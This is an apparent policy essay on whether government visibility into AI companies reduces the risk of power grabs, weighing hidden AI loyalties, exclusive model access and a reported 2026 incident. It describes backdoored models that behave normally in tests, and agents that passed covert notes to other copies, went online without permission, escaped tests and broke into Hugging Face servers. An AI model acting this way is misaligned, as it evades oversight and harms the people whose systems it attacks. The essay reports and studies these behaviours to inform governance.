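The most straightforward danger is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, because soldiers and officials have to carry out the orders. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the soldiers' jobs, and their developers had trained them to obey the president above the law, nobody would be able to refuse. A company's chief executive could likewise use AI to replace the engineers, lawyers and security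 staff who might resign or talk to a journalist. The danger is greater with a government, which already has an army.

A leader could also use hidden loyalties. Someone with access to a model's training could teach it to behave normally in tests but favour one person when it mattered. If that model then helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and government departments and armed forces might eventually depend on systems that share it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person is much more complicated than a reaction to a date, so the experiment shows only that a hidden trigger can survive such training. Companies have the best opportunity to install a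 hidden loyalty because their staff train the models. An intelligence agency could also do it if it ran its own AI project or abused the access it gets when it helps a developer with security.

A group that alone controlled the best model could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers, without having to tamper with it. Executives could keep such a model inside the company for safety reasons, and officials could classify it for security reasons. Either reason might be sincere at first. The group's lead could then grow, because the model would help build better ones.

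To catch these schemes, outsiders would need to know who can give an AI system orders, how its developer trained it, and which unreleased models exist. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to share information about their models with several independent groups, and both the executive and the legislature to hire more technical experts. They also want rules that prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup, so they don't treat a better-informed president as a sufficient safeguard.

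### What outsiders learned late about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so the case is a good test of how soon outsiders hear about such models, even though nobody was trying to seize power.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent left a note in a shared software store for the many other copies of its model, which were working on separate tasks. On 26 May an agent got onto the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but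 the staff on call let the test continue. Starting on 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told the police but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day. It described the agents' improvised message board at a security conference in August, but the public learned about the missed warnings only on 26 August, three months after an OpenAI team had seen the first of them.

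The OpenAI managers who dealt with a security incident on 5 July also hadn't realised that the agents were communicating. Their staff erased the messages by accident while rebuilding the software store, and testing resumed. Governments that rely on companies' reports can learn only what the companies themselves have understood.

If OpenAI had reported the unplanned internet access on 26 May, officials would have had 46 days' warning before the break-in. They might not have acted on it, since in May the incident probably looked like a few agents cheating on a test. But state law probably didn't require a report at any point, since California officials said that even the attack fell below their threshold. Arnold and Llerena explain that the state laws cover only one kind of incident without actual harm, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic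 risk. That is very hard to establish before anyone has investigated.

Federal testing didn't help much. Government testers were examining GPT-5.6 until its public release on 9 July. On 8 July, agents in OpenAI's own tests found a new way onto the internet. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI had told officials about the security incident of 5 July. In any case, the government was testing a product about to go on sale, and a different model was mainly responsible.

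Legislators had trouble getting information after the Hugging Face breach. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still requesting a briefing. Rep. Greg Casar's office later complained that OpenAI had answered his questions inadequately and hadn't released its logs. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* quotes Senator Josh Hawley as saying the outside investigators "had limited visibility" into what had led to the attack. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

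METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was one of those outside investigators. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and study their training data. That access might let them find a hidden loyalty as well as an accident. Without such access, the police would have found it very hard to tell an accidental attack from one that an executive had ordered.

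### A simple sum

Suppose that, without government visibility, there is a 4 per cent chance over the next 20 years that a small group in a company will gain unchecked power through AI, and a 1 per cent chance that a small group in a government will. These figures are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Arrangement | Risk from companies | Risk from governments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments see very little | 4% | 1% | 5% |
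| Several institutions hold the information | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| One office holds everything | 2% | 5% | 7% |

Visibility lowers total risk only if it reduces the risk from companies by more than it increases the risk from governments. Total risk falls by one percentage point when several institutions hold the information, but rises by two when one office holds it all. Companies are equally well supervised in both cases, but the single office could use its knowledge to take control itself. Visibility leaves total risk unchanged when the risk from the state is 3 per cent.

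Adding the percentages slightly overstates the total risk because both events could happen. If the two risks are independent, the error is at most about 0.1 percentage points.

The risks of state abuse and unchecked private power are hard to change separately. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report does little good if it sits in a state agency with limited authority. They want governors, legislatures and federal officials to see it because those people could act on it, but some of them could also misuse it. Sharing reports with the officials who would most reduce the risk from companies therefore often adds most to the risk of state abuse.

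The sum also treats the two outcomes as equally bad. The middle arrangement removes two points of company risk and adds one point of state risk, so it is no longer worthwhile if a government with unchecked power would do more than twice as much harm as a company with it. If the company would do more than twice as much harm as the government, even the single office is worth having.

The two risks also interact. A frightened government could use an accident at an AI company as a reason to take the company over, so supervision that prevents accidents may also prevent some state abuse. A president who wanted a loyal AI workforce would probably need a developer to build it, so an unsupervised company could be useful to him. A coup planned by a president and a chief executive together would be an abuse of both state and private power.

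Most importantly, the sum leaves out misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and misuse by outsiders such as criminals and terrorists. Suppose these add a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe, which visibility reduces to 4 per cent. The total risk is then 11 per cent with little visibility, 8 per cent if several institutions have visibility, and 11 per cent if a single office does. Someone who worries mostly about misalignment could therefore accept a good deal of state-abuse risk. People who agree about every political danger could still disagree about visibility.

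### Who is more dangerous?

People who fear governments most can point out that states already have armies, prisons and tax collectors, and that most citizens can't leave a country as easily as customers can leave a company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have looked after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. If AI did these jobs, governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

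*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to states that live on oil money. Once AI earned most of a country's income, the government could tax the companies that owned it and ignore everyone else. Rulers with oil revenue do depend less on taxpayers. The paper exaggerates, however, when it says most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is a counterexample to the comparison because it was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so the institutions a country has before the money arrives probably matter. The paper recommends that governments start taxing the use of AI models soon, while they still have a reason to spend the money on the public.

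This argument doesn't depend on privileged information, since a government could drift away from its citizens over several decades without seeing any developer's files. Access to those files would make only a modest difference. But officials who already had little need for citizens would be more dangerous if they also had early access to the best models. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that informal monitoring of AI companies is relatively easy and can turn into steering them as more powerful AI seems close. It also argues that existing law is adequate for a government to take control of advanced AI, a stronger claim than the cases on seizure support.

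People who fear companies most start from the fact that companies are unelected. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center (2024), a research centre on democracy, argues that it is "self-evidently undemocratic" to let a few companies decide whether to develop AGI, and that a company's board can't adequately represent everyone the technology will affect. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a subtler kind of power in essays promoting AGI. It argues that these essays present AGI as the next stage of history, so slower development or different management hardly comes up, and the people most affected have no part in choosing.

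The Hugging Face attack gave critics of AI companies a concrete example. In July, *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, said the lack of binding federal standards put people in unnecessary danger. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

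Public Citizen and Bonta accuse OpenAI of carelessness, though, not of seeking to rule anyone, so most of their complaint belongs under misalignment in the sum above. California's finances offer better evidence of private power. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. A government that depends on two companies for its budget has a reason to go easy on them. Bonta sued anyway, so the dependence hasn't yet put OpenAI beyond the law.

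OpenAI's leaders also say they fear concentrated power. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, have written that the safer future is one in which "power is broadly distributed", and that society should adapt to AI as it adapted to cars, with better roads and traffic laws. Broad access would make it harder to stage a coup through exclusive access to powerful AI. But the model behind the Hugging Face attack was available only inside OpenAI. The company had good reasons not to sell it, so even a sincere policy of broad access may not cover the most powerful models.

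### Keeping the state and society in balance

Others object to choosing between the two dangers. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows an idea from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong. A state that is too strong becomes what they call a Despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. A state that is too weak is an Absent Leviathan, and its people suffer violence or domination by local strongmen. In the corridor between these, the state and society each have to keep growing stronger to match the other.

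Justin Bullock and his co-authors think AI could make a state either too powerful or too weak. A state with AGI could watch and control people more closely than any before it. If powerful AI spread quickly to everyone else, the state might no longer be able to govern. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight of AI, and rules that can adapt. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock compares the task to walking a tightrope. He writes that criminals will outwit governments that adopt AI too slowly, while adopting it too fast may enable AI surveillance.

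*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tests the theory by asking language models to score the power of the state and of society in various countries over time. In the scores from Claude Opus 4.8, Britain and the United States stay in the corridor or end there. China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. Chile leaves after the 1973 coup and moves back after 1990. India ends with about 8 for society and 8.5 for the state, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo with about 3.2 for each. These results mostly match the book, but the models were almost certainly trained on the book, or at least on a good deal of writing about it, so the scores are weak evidence for the theory. They also can't show where the corridor would lie in a country with AGI.

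It's also unclear where an AI company belongs in this picture. It isn't part of the state, but its interests may be quite different from those of ordinary citizens, so a stronger OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean a stronger society. Still, the idea implies that whenever a government gains a new way to see inside companies, legislators, courts, journalists and the public should gain a new way to see how the government uses it. In the sum, this would move a country from the last row of the table towards the middle one.

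### One project or several?

The government could learn the most about frontier AI if it ran or closely controlled the only project developing it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this arrangement with letting several companies continue.

With only one Western project, companies would no longer be tempted to neglect safety in order to beat each other, though teams inside the project might still compete. But companies can also compete to look more responsible, by publishing safety research or examining each other's models, and regulation could restrain the worst racing. In a race with China, pooling all the West's chips might give the United States a bigger lead and more time to be careful, but it might also make China pool its own.

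A single project could also make security better or worse. It would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target, and China might start trying sooner and harder to steal its model weights.

Forethought doubts the idea because of the third effect, on power. A single project would remove competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so others would fall further behind. It would also be closer to the president, who can pay more attention to one project than to five. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access would both become easier to arrange. Designers could add checks and balances, but these would be policies, which a powerful project could abandon more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

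In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad, but its best guess is "probably net bad" because of power concentration. That seems about right, but it depends heavily on the alternative. Keeping several companies separate protects the public much less if they are already so close to the government that they do whatever officials ask.

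The Hugging Face attack slightly strengthens the case for having several AI projects rather than one. Hugging Face caught the intruder and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said afterwards that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Hugging Face benefits from openness, but his point applies equally to a single government project. If such a project had attacked one of its own contractors, the contractor might have had a security clearance and a duty to keep quiet.

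Another possibility is a project run by several governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) looks at how desirable this would be and what the best feasible version might be. Forethought calls the series work in progress and doesn't plan to continue most of it. A shared project might make a coup harder, because officials from other countries would see the models and could object. But they would need real access, and the government hosting the data centres could lock them out.

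### Does ignorance make governments more coercive?

Supporters of government visibility into AI can also argue that it protects companies, because an official who doesn't understand a model may assume the worst and demand something drastic where a well-informed one would ask for a small repair. But people who worry about misuse argue that information gives officials pretexts for coercion. Pressure on companies should ease as officials learn more if they act mainly out of alarm, but it should continue or become better aimed if they mainly use what they learn as a pretext.

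The order against Anthropic's Fable 5 mostly fits the first prediction, because officials lifted it after talks with the company's technical staff. But Anthropic had also added safeguards by then, so officials may have relented because they had got what they wanted.

Some of the reaction to the Hugging Face attack also looks like alarm. Within days, members of Congress proposed a Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Arnold and Llerena noted that month that the public, and possibly some policymakers, knew "remarkably little" about what had happened. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that words such as "rogue" encouraged groupthink. She thought people were confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward for a task OpenAI had given the models. A second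 bill from that week, which would require independent security audits, looks much less like panic. It appears to be the FRONTIER Act, whose main ideas had been in a draft since June.

Governments can also fail to act because they know too little. Officials knew little about the Hugging Face attack in July, which did more known damage than the Fable jailbreak, but the federal government isn't known to have issued a similar order against OpenAI. One reason may be that OpenAI stopped the tests itself and quarantined the main model. Officials may also have learned from the Fable dispute, or simply preferred OpenAI.

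The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits the second prediction better. Even after the government dropped its main factual claim, it kept defending the designation in court with other arguments. If ignorance had caused the dispute, better information should have ended it. The allegations in *Vullo* are a clearer example of pretext, because the regulator's information about the insurers was accurate.

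Publishing more information has also brought OpenAI more legal trouble. Hawley opened his investigation in September, citing "new, disturbing evidence" after the company published its technical report. Axios reported that alarm about AI was also rising quickly in Congress. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, several of which the technical report had described. Investigating a company and suing it under a published law isn't coercion or misuse, and Bonta may well be right. But Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than those that don't, and other developers have presumably noticed that this happened to OpenAI.

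The two explanations seem to apply to different officials. Suppose that when officials who want to act against a developer are badly informed, the sincere ones overreact 20 per cent of the time, and those with some other motive abuse their power 30 per cent of the time. When they are well informed, the sincere officials overreact only 5 per cent of the time, but the others succeed in abusing their power 60 per cent of the time, because they have better material to use against the developer.

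If ten of the 100 occasions involve officials with another motive, information cuts the number of wrongful actions from 21 to about 11. If 50 do, information raises it from 25 to about 33. Information makes no difference to the total when one in three do. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that information does more good than harm in a fairly honest government. They also suggest that this can reverse quickly if the government changes, and a testing agreement signed under one president will probably still exist under the next.

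Counting all actions equally may make a well-informed government look better than it is. An overreaction can end quickly once someone explains the facts, as perhaps happened with the Fable order, but an official who uses a company's secrets to gain control of it has no reason to stop.

The kind of information also matters. To avoid overreacting, officials mostly need to know how a model works, what its safeguards do and how a developer could fix a fault. To pressure the company, they benefit most from knowing about its cash, customers and launch dates. A testing body could collect the technical information and leave out most of the commercial information, but officials could still misuse some of what it collected. They need to know about weaknesses in a model's safeguards to protect the public, and the same weaknesses would give them a good pretext for an order.
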